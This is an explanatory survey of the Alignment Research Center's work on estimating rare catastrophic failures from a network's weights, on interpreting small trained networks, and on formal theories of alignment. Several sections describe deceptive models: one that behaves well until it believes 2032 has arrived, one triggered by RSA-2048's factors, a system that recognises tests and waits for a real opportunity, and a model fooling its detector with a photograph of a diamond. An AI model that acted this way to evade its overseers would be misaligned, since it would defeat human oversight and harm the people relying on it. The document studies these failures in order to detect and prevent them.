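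The explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14. Checking the four pieces that don't need balance takes another 4 in total, and checking the two that do takes 11 each. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection, so it counts this network as fully understood. The estimate took a handful of operations, while measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

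### Why checking every piece stops working

The next network takes three numbers as input, has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. An explanation that checked its pieces one by one would already be too long to count as a good one, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several pieces as one. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though with less confidence.

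The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. Each neuron can be on or off after each number, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most can't occur, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that checked each pattern separately would soon need more bits than writing down all the weights. Since training can't have done more selection than the weights can record, such an explanation could never count as full understanding. It would also take far longer than sampling.

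The researchers therefore looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far, which equals the sum of their values after each step. At each step, neuron 2's new value is the sum of the pair's old values, and neuron 4's is the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 5 and 4, the pair's values go from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0).

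Three more neurons use this pair. One measures how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. The other two make a similar comparison, but each leaves out one earlier number. This is useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest.

The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC hasn't been able to explain most of them. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. The network is right 95.3% of the time, but ARC couldn't derive that figure from the weights as efficiently as it could estimate it by sampling.

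The researchers learned enough from the three networks to build better ones by hand.

| Numbers in the list | Trained network | Built by hand | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

For two numbers, rounding the weights to 1 or −1 is enough to make the balance exact. The comparison for ten numbers is less even, because the hand-built network has 22 neurons instead of 16, which gives it 726 parameters. The hand-built network computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, an idea the researchers got from the trained network. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own. Knowing a good way to do a task, even one partly learned from a network, is therefore weak evidence about how that network does it.

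### What readers found in the largest network

ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic estimate for the 432-parameter network that is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC suggests testing each method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so that a method can't succeed through one lucky guess.

One reader of *AlgZoo* found that a simple formula predicts the activity of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation overall, but only about 95% in some cases. The reader had not yet examined the other neurons or fully worked out how the weights produce this behaviour.

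Martin Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set all the inputs except the largest two to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy. He also found that the neurons' values follow a spiral as the network reads the list. The final weights convert the angle along this spiral into a position, and a smaller correction distinguishes the second-largest number from the largest.

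A commenter in the discussion of *AlgZoo* asked whether this argument could become a mechanistic estimate, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane then found that the set of active neurons is quite stable after a large input. While that set stays fixed, all the later steps combine into a single linear operation that can be analysed with ordinary mathematics. He wasn't sure this was exactly what the challenge required. His analysis covers the clean case with only two nonzero inputs, whereas the 95.3% depends on how often the other inputs disrupt it.

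The challenge appears to remain open. In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described such estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". The contest uses networks with random weights, and ARC hopes to adapt the methods later to follow each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) had shown that mechanistic methods can beat sampling on random networks with wide layers.

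ARC argues that researchers hoping to understand language models fully should first be able to understand networks like these easily, since language models can do the same tasks with ease. This standard is reasonable, but small networks may be unusually hard to understand for their size. With only 16 neurons for ten numbers, almost every neuron has to do several things at once. OpenAI's sparse models became easier to read when the team made them wider without adding connections. A larger network might therefore find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to follow, though researchers would still have to locate the relevant part and show that nothing else interferes.

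### Whether safety work needs this much understanding

Many researchers would reply that they can make AI systems safer without understanding them in this sense. Work at Anthropic provides good evidence for this. AI agents acting as alignment researchers found ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. They judged the methods by safety benchmarks and by Petri, an audit that tests a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

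Partial explanations can be useful too. OpenAI's team had explained only one small circuit in its sparse model, but correctly predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on research at ARC, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur, without a full account of the model. ARC says partial success could be useful for such purposes.

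The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, an October 2024 talk, likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do, and prefers a mix of methods. A mix seems sensible given how little anyone has proved about real language models. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director also calls its programme an ambitious bet.

Behavioural tests show only what a model does when tested. ARC wants to know whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in any unusual situation. Such a system might recognise that a tempting situation was a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity. More tests would not settle the question. An explanation that leaves out an unknown part of the network would not settle it either, because the dangerous behaviour could depend on that part.

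Answering that question might still take less than full understanding. For example, a developer can limit how far Steerling-8B's named concepts push it towards a token without understanding how it computes them. But this depends on structure that Guide Labs deliberately built into the model. Training gave the 432-parameter network no such structure. ARC asked only for the network's accuracy, but nearly every neuron affects it, so the researchers could safely ignore very little.

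## Estimating rare failures from a model's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies small networks because it hopes to eventually calculate how likely a large one is to do something catastrophic. Testing can't measure a probability as low as one in a trillion, but ARC thinks it might be possible to deduce an estimate from the model's weights. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if nobody had ever seen the model fail.

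Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the kind of failure ARC has in mind. A model works out the current year from whatever it reads, behaves well until it thinks 2032 has arrived, then does something completely different. Testers could show it fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might spot mistakes in them. ARC would instead have testers describe a large range of articles, leaving details such as the president's name random. The testers wouldn't need to know which combination of details would convince the model, only that one might.

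### Training against an estimate

In ARC's plan, a detector C takes the output of a model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, so the average of C over a distribution of inputs is the probability of catastrophe on that distribution. An adversary looks for a distribution on which this probability is high, while training adjusts M to lower it. The detector could be a group of AI systems that investigates each output at length, which would be too slow to check every output when the model is in use.

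The usual way to measure an average is to try random inputs. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million trials will almost certainly include no failures, and training will have none to correct.

Suppose, however, that researchers study the detector and find that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold together. They also find that the conditions are independent, and that each holds one time in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then

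10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million trials each, or three million in total.

The calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC's methods may presume independence by default, so the explanation of the network, which need not be human-readable, has to include any structure that makes conditions dependent.

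### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture that a suitable explanation can always match random sampling the matching sampling principle. The first version says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
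- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic, so it can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

Here M_θ is the model and detector combined, and E and Var are the average and variance of its output over random inputs x. O means "up to a constant factor".

The quantity 1/ε² corresponds to a number of samples. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its error can't exceed the typical error from averaging 10,000 samples. For an output that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, that error is 0.005.

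ARC defends the principle by arguing that sampling is a blind search, and that someone who understands a network should be able to search more cleverly. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and returns 1 on 49% of inputs. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell this apart from 50%. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

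With time for only 512 runs, the method would count those results and treat both outcomes as equally likely for each of the other combinations, which is only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

This first version has a loophole, because π can contain the answer. An explanation as long as a network's weights has plenty of room for one number, and G could output that number without using any knowledge of the network.

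To close the loophole, ARC splits the input into two parts, a context c and the rest, x. The estimator now has to work out the average over x for a context chosen at random, and the error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The explanation π cannot depend on c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many for π to list, so π has to contain something more general about the network. The condition applies to the average context because no explanation written in advance could cover the worst ones. For example, c could be a program that the network runs.

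Because an explanation is useless unless someone can find it, ARC has another version of the principle, in which a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same amount of time. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

The third condition matters because ordinary sampling meets the other two on average. But "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so outsiders can't check whether a method counts, though Hilton says ARC's researchers can tell in most cases. Mike Winer's overview for ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), extends the ban on generalising from samples to a network's internal parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume they are correlated on others. It may choose at random which inputs to examine,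 as long as it draws no conclusions about the rest.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method, cumulant propagation, starts with a description of all the inputs and calculates how each layer of a network changes that description, instead of running inputs through the network.

The description consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much values spread out and vary together. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

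A tiny network shows how this works. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1, and it computes

A = ReLU(x₁), B = ReLU(x₂), output = ReLU(A − B)

Suppose we want the average output. A and B both average about 0.40, so A − B averages 0. If we tracked only averages, we would estimate the average output as ReLU(0), which is 0. This is too low, because the output is never negative and is sometimes positive.

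We can improve the estimate by tracking variances as well. A and B each have a variance of 0.34, so A − B has a variance of 0.68. For a normal distribution with average 0 and that variance, the average after ReLU is 0.33. The true answer is 0.28. The error remains because A − B isn't normally distributed. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. Its third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, but including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.31.

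In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, and such sums are usually close to normally distributed. The approximation therefore improves with width. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. The nonlinear function is harder to handle, so the method replaces it with a series of polynomials and drops the later terms.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has nearly 17 million third-order cumulants if we count every ordering, though a compressed form needs far fewer numbers. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once are much larger than the others, so the method has to give them special treatment. When ARC's researchers left this out, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

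### Results on random problems

ARC first tried the matching sampling principle on a geometry problem: estimating the chance that a random direction is within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions. Each condition selects half of space, so the chance is the fraction of space where all k half-spaces overlap. When k is 2, the chance depends on the angle between the two directions. It is a quarter if they are at right angles and a third if they are 60 degrees apart.

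With many directions, there is no such simple formula. ARC's algorithm takes the directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the overlap so far. It then calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC proved that, for random directions, the algorithm's error shrinks at least as fast as the error from sampling with the same amount of computation. The same approach works for some other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

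*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), stacks of ordinary neuron layers without attention. The researchers drew the weights at random and then estimated each network's average output from its weights.

They proved that for a network with layers of n neurons, the best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. At a width of 1,000, that would make it a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function instead of ReLU, and a fairly demanding accuracy target.

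The experiments used ReLU networks with layers of up to 256 neurons. With two hidden layers of that width, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Efficiency here is measured by the number of arithmetic operations. In ARC's current code, minor operations take up most of the running time.

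The researchers also estimated how often a value inside a network with four hidden layers exceeded a high threshold. The same amount of computation allowed 5,695 sampling runs, which would usually miss any event rarer than about one in 5,700. For such events, guessing a probability of zero would be more accurate than sampling. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000.

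In a small demonstration, the researchers used the estimates to train a network with layers of 8 neurons to imitate a random network with layers of 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

ARC's results on trained language models are weaker. Hilton and colleagues took transformers with one to four layers and estimated the probability of outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Their best method based on the model's internals was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that choice. Importance sampling has to find such inputs, which might be very hard if a model fails only when its input convincingly indicates that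 the year is 2032.

### A contest to improve the estimates

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened the problem of random networks to the public, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in Phase 1, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in Phase 2, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the announcement from the host, AIcrowd. Phase 2 closed on 17 October. In both phases, the computing budget was enough for roughly 65,000 runs of the network.

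Cumulant propagation should work better on the Phase 2 networks. ARC's researchers conjecture that the method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was one-eighth as large in Phase 2 as in Phase 1.

Final results don't appear to be public, and the published entries may not represent the best ones. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than the entrant's own. Almost none of those 864 had a public description.

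One documented Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes three quarters of its estimate from second-order cumulant propagation and a quarter from sampling. On 100 public test networks, its error was about 25% below its baseline, and it used about 9% of the computing budget. Mixing the two methods is a sensible way to get an accurate estimate, but the result isn't mechanistic, because the sampled quarter assumes that the sampled inputs are typical. A high contest score therefore doesn't necessarily show progress towards estimates that a deceptive model couldn't fool.

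### What the full plan still needs

Winer lists the ingredients for applying this work to a powerful AI system:

- mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation
- tools that notice structure as training adds it to the weights, and turn it into advice for the estimators
- a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT
- a mathematical function that scores how good the model's outputs are
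- optionally, a way to tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons

Nearly all of ARC's results so far concern the estimators, mostly for networks with random weights. In a random network, nothing coordinates the neurons, so high-order cumulants tend to be small. Training can coordinate many neurons, and an estimator that omits the high-order cumulants may then miss the behaviour that matters. ARC has made partial progress on wide networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It hasn't yet explained the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and would regard continued failure as "a huge red flag".

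### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's confidence that advice always exists comes from an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He proposes that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Suppose such a circuit maps 30 bits to 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of getting none is around e⁻¹⁰²⁴. A circuit with no such cases must surely have some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has none because it always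 turns the final zeros into ones.

More generally, the circuits have 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checking program that can be made to accept any circuit with the coincidence by giving it a suitable short piece of advice, but that rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. "Efficient" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice are at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.

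The advice need not be a proof, because the program may accept a few circuits that lack the coincidence. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every logical formula that can never be true has a short proof that it can't. Most computer scientists doubt that claim. Allowing some mistakes makes ARC's conjecture much weaker and so more plausible.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023 but had not worked on it directly for a while when *A computational no-coincidence principle* was published. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the coincidence by pure luck. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture implies much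 stronger versions of itself under an additional assumption, though a participant in the discussion saw no reason to think the assumption true.

ARC's belief in its whole programme is based partly on the conjecture, and ARC says it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted. A proof would have a smaller effect than a refutation, because the conjecture doesn't cover how to find the advice or whether the advice would produce a good estimate for a neural network.

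David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the general principle but finds it at least somewhat plausible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he worries more about creating a formal language for such explanations. Mathematicians have a formal language for proofs, but they have never had one for the informal arguments they have long used for believing unproved statements.

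### Obfuscated weights and hidden triggers

Even if every network has a short explanation, people may be unable to find it from the finished weights. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what can be learned by running it. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, analysing them would be no better than testing the network.

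ARC proposes to track training and record each new piece of structure in the explanation as it appears in the weights, before later changes can disguise it. Winer uses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, to show how much a network's origin can reveal. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, though recreating it from them would take as long as training it did. If ARC is right that tracking training is necessary, its method might not work on a finished model that comes without a record of its training.

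A model could also hide the trigger for its bad behaviour instead of its weights. In a post also called *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't produce them. Any ordinary distribution of test inputs gives the right factors a probability so close to zero that even a perfect estimate would be too small to affect training.

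Hilton suggests that testers could describe some distributions as "all inputs that pass this check" without being able to produce such an input. The estimator would have to reason from the description. For RSA-2048, the check would be whether the two factors in the input multiply to RSA-2048. The trigger would then be common within the distribution, but ARC has no worked-out method for estimating what a model does on inputs that nobody can generate.

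### Inputs from the real world

The random networks in ARC's experiments receive normally distributed numbers, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Matolcsi imagines a model that fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, the probability of failure is 8 in a trillion if the properties are independent and one in 5,000 if they always appear together. The actual probability depends on how people write, and the weights may contain no information about that.

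ARC replies that the estimator needs no more knowledge of the world than the model has. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what this means. He also gives a test that he thinks is probably impossible. The estimator has to calculate how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random words, to write at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could reach that ending in an enormous number of unlikely ways.

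Winer distinguishes between what can be learned from samples and what has to be deduced. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help, so ARC is willing to measure facts like that. The justification is that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world that way. In a simple case where the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown average, researchers could estimate that average from samples and then calculate the model's behaviour mechanistically.

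It is less clear which facts to take as given for language. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and an explanation of the network can't go much deeper. But if researchers also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" without further explanation, they would learn nothing about whether it was deceiving them. Matolcsi feared that ARC had no principled way to decide which facts to accept like this. He also worried that a search for explanations would waste effort on things the model had not learned. For instance, it might derive the law of gravity from two facts that the model had only memorised.

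In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC says that it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. ARC would assume only facts about the data, preferring the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This gives ARC a clearer rule for what to assume, though the researcher admits that it makes the programme look much more ambitious. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, and he would put it much lower.

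### A score for the estimator to use

ARC's whole plan depends on the detector, and a model smarter than the detector might learn to fool it. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and the detector checks whether the diamond is visible on camera. Normally it is visible because it is still there. If the system let someone steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the diamond would still appear on camera, but for an unusual reason, and the method would flag this. Winer says that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

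The plan also needs a definition of good behaviour. Winer asks for a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. The function must be well defined, but it could be far too slow to compute in practice. Winer prefers an AI system that keeps its user safe, helps with what the user currently wants, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. The function would then have to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

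## What a formal theory of alignment would need to specify

ARC's missing scoring function is part of a larger problem, which is that nobody has stated exactly what good behaviour by an AI system is. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, Leike described two ways to keep future systems aligned. Alignment research could stay ahead of AI capabilities indefinitely, or someone could find a solution that works for systems of any ability. The second begins with a formal theory. Leike listed seven things the theory would have to handle and said he didn't know how to approach it. Each of the seven requires a mathematical object that is missing or incomplete.

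### Leike's seven requirements

A formal theory of alignment needs a definition that researchers generally accept. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that researchers disagree about both what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. Some want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Some want AI systems, as people actually use them, to meet an outside standard such as fairness. Others want to ensure that very powerful future systems don't pursue goals that lead to a takeover. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements serves the first two, but people worried about takeover may object that it also makes a scheming model more competent. A proof that a system is aligned in one sense might therefore show nothing about whether it is aligned in the others.

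A formal theory of alignment would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the principal's verdict for tasks that the principal can't understand. If an AI writes two security protocols and one has a subtle flaw, a principal who can't see the flaw will rate them equally. Leike considers such tasks a key difficulty, and in *Alignment is not solved*, an update from January 2026, he still regards them as the unsolved hard problem. He now aims to build an AI that does alignment research as well as people do, and to leave the alignment of superintelligence to it. People could still read and judge that AI's work, but a commenter objected that many copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them.

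People's preferences are also inconsistent and biased, so the theory needs a rule for inferring what they want from their choices. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, no utility function fits their choices, because there is no way to number the drinks so that the preferred one always has the higher number. Even consistent choices can be ambiguous. A person who loses every game of chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or might be losing on purpose.

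With several principals, the theory needs a way to combine their preferences. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions, though Leike points out that voting is still meaningful. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates decisions to an agent who may not act in her interests. With several agents, loyalty may not be enough, because two AI negotiators could each serve their own client faithfully and still reach a deadlock that both clients would have preferred to avoid.

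The theory must also identify which part of a system is the agent, or avoid having to. A coding assistant may consist of a language model, a program that runs the model's commands and a person who approves them, and it isn't obvious which of these has the goal. The learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme, aims to develop a function that takes a description of the whole system and returns the agents in it.

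Leike's next item covers three problems. The first is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that logic already settles. Someone who can't compute a distant digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is 7 at one in ten, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1. A formal theory of alignment needs probabilities suited to a reasoner with limited time.

Embedded agency concerns agents that are part of the world they act on. Textbook models treat the agent as separate from its world, which works for a chess program because its moves never alter the program. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise without that separation. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical object whose parts can change or work against each other. An AI deciding whether to rewrite its own code would need a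 decision theory that covers choices that change the agent making them.

Inner misalignment occurs when training produces a system whose goal differs from the one that training rewards. A network trained in mazes where the exit is always green might learn to look for green things. To rule this out, the theory needs a function from a network's weights to its goals. Interpretability research is far from providing one, given that ARC couldn't explain most of the neurons in a network with 432 parameters.

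Finally, Leike wants the theory to cover robustness. It would need to specify a probability distribution over inputs and a limit on failures that depends on how bad they are. A model that fails once in a million requests and receives 100 million a day will fail about 100 times a day. People might accept 100 spelling mistakes a day, but not 100 sets of instructions for making a weapon.

Leike thought the closest existing work was probably cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he said fails most of these requirements.

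### Defining alignment by order of preference

A simple first attempt ignores most of the list. It assumes that a human H and an AI A have utility functions, U_H and U_A, over the same options. A is aligned with H if, for every pair of options x and y,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

The intention is that A must share H's preferences but may prefer either option when H is indifferent. The formula achieves neither.

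An AI that gives every option a utility of 0 counts as aligned, because 0 ≤ 0 is true whatever H prefers. This AI would be indifferent between poisoning H and making H a cup of tea. Now suppose H likes red and blue cups equally. Then U_H(red) ≤ U_H(blue) and U_H(blue) ≤ U_H(red) are both true, so an aligned AI must also give the cups equal utility, and one with even a slight preference for blue cups counts as misaligned.

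Replacing both ≤ signs with < solves these two problems. A must then prefer whatever H prefers, and can break ties as it likes. But two agents can rank everything in the same order and still disagree about risk:

| Option | Utility for H | Utility for A |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 9 |
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Even chance of best or worst | 5 | 5 |

Given a choice between the middle option and the gamble, H would gamble and A would not.

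We could require A to agree with H about gambles as well. If both maximise expected utility and H isn't indifferent to everything, U_A then has to equal U_H multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This again rules out letting A break ties. Suppose H gives both cups a utility of 0 and a cure for an illness 10, and A agrees except that it gives the blue cup 1. They can have either a blue cup for certain, or a 5% chance of the cure and otherwise a red cup. The second option is worth 0.5 to both of them. H prefers it to the blue cup, but A would take the blue cup, so H would lose a chance of a cure because of a preference that seemed harmless.

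An AI with the same utilities as its principal could still make bad decisions if it has false beliefs. For example, an AI that wants what a patient wants may recommend the wrong operation because it misreads the scan. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) therefore bases the decision to delegate on a system's accuracy and reach as well as its alignment. Reach matters because an AI that can do more than its principal faces different decisions than the principal would have.

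### A complete goal written as mathematics

Researchers disagree about how much a theory has to specify. Orthogonal, a research organisation, wants a goal written entirely in mathematics that would lead to a good world if a powerful AI pursued it. Its main candidate is the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). In QACI, a person receives a question in a computer file and later saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different, rather than on a list of human values.

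Leake and Persson define this mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They start with a probability distribution over possible universes, each a computation that runs forward from a starting state. To find the question file in a universe, they use pairs of programs. One program separates the file's bits from the rest of the universe, and the other puts them back together. Giving the second program different bits produces a universe in which the file held a different question. The formalism gives more weight to simple, fast programs, which discourages contrived ways of finding the file.

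The new question asks for a good way to score the actions available to the AI. The definition then specifies a search for the answer in that universe's future. The answer carries a signature, calculated from the question and the answer's contents, that distinguishes it from other data. It must be a mathematical function that gives each action a score from 0 to 1, and it can build on further QACI questions, so the person doesn't have to solve everything in one sitting.

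Leaving out many details, the simplest version of an action's final score is an average over hypotheses h about which universe this is and where the files are:

Score(a) = Σ P(h) · u_h(a)

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, and u_h is the scoring function the person would write if h were true. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their scoring functions give an action 0.9 and 0.2, the action's overall score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

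No computer could calculate this exactly. Leake replies in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that the AI only has to guess well. People can't calculate what a friend is thinking from the history of the universe either, but they make decent guesses. The AI would choose one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stop. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI.

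QACI avoids some of Leike's requirements. It has to find a file instead of an agent, and it leaves logical uncertainty to the AI. Inner misalignment remains a problem, because the plan assumes an AI that cares only about solving the mathematical problem and can affect the world only through its answer. Leake acknowledges that such an AI is still hard to build. The mathematics is also unfinished. For example, Leake and Persson list conditions for the function that makes the signatures but don't supply one, and they worry that the search for the files could go wrong.

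*all we need is a pointer* defends the approach by arguing that a superintelligent AI will work out human values anyway, so its goal only has to point to them. The post also acknowledges that if the goal pointed to something else, the AI would pursue that instead. One commenter objected that a single person's reflection could be mistaken or selfish, and said they wouldn't trust even their own with so much power. They would rather point the AI at a social process that most people had good reason to trust.

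### A process for finding out what people value

Leike also wants a process that includes all of humanity, gives everyone equal power over the result, works within existing institutions, and stays outside the control of any company or single country. Most people should be able to understand it, and it shouldn't take decades. It should also let values change, since Leike thinks that locking in the values of the early 21st century would probably be catastrophic. A formal theory built around this process couldn't use one permanent utility function as its target.

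These aims can conflict. Suppose 95 people mildly prefer one policy and five people desperately need another. The five would lose an equal vote, although Leike says the process must not disregard views that matter greatly to a minority. Giving more weight to stronger preferences would help them, but it would also reward anyone who exaggerates. Leike accepts that there may be no process that satisfies all these aims. As a test, he asks which process we would all agree to if we didn't know where or when we would be born.

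He also considers a shortcut, similar to QACI, in which a capable and aligned AI works out what the process would have concluded. He expects most people wouldn't accept the result as legitimate. He therefore wants the process, unlike QACI, to involve talking to people from every part of humanity, perhaps through a chatbot that speaks their languages.

### Safety without a complete theory of values

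The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets a lower standard. His main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. In his account, people solve the problem if they avoid this outcome, build superintelligent agents, and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence by being able to safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. He considers the problem avoided if people never build such agents, and handled if they build them and stay safe but can use them only for limited tasks.

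None of this requires an AI to share the values people would hold after unlimited reflection, a standard Carlsmith calls complete alignment. The usual argument for that standard is that a small error in a superintelligence's long-term goals would ruin the future, because it would pursue those goals to extremes and nobody would be able to correct it. Carlsmith doubts both assumptions. People may be able to limit what an AI can do, keep the power to correct it, and train it to follow firm rules such as not lying.

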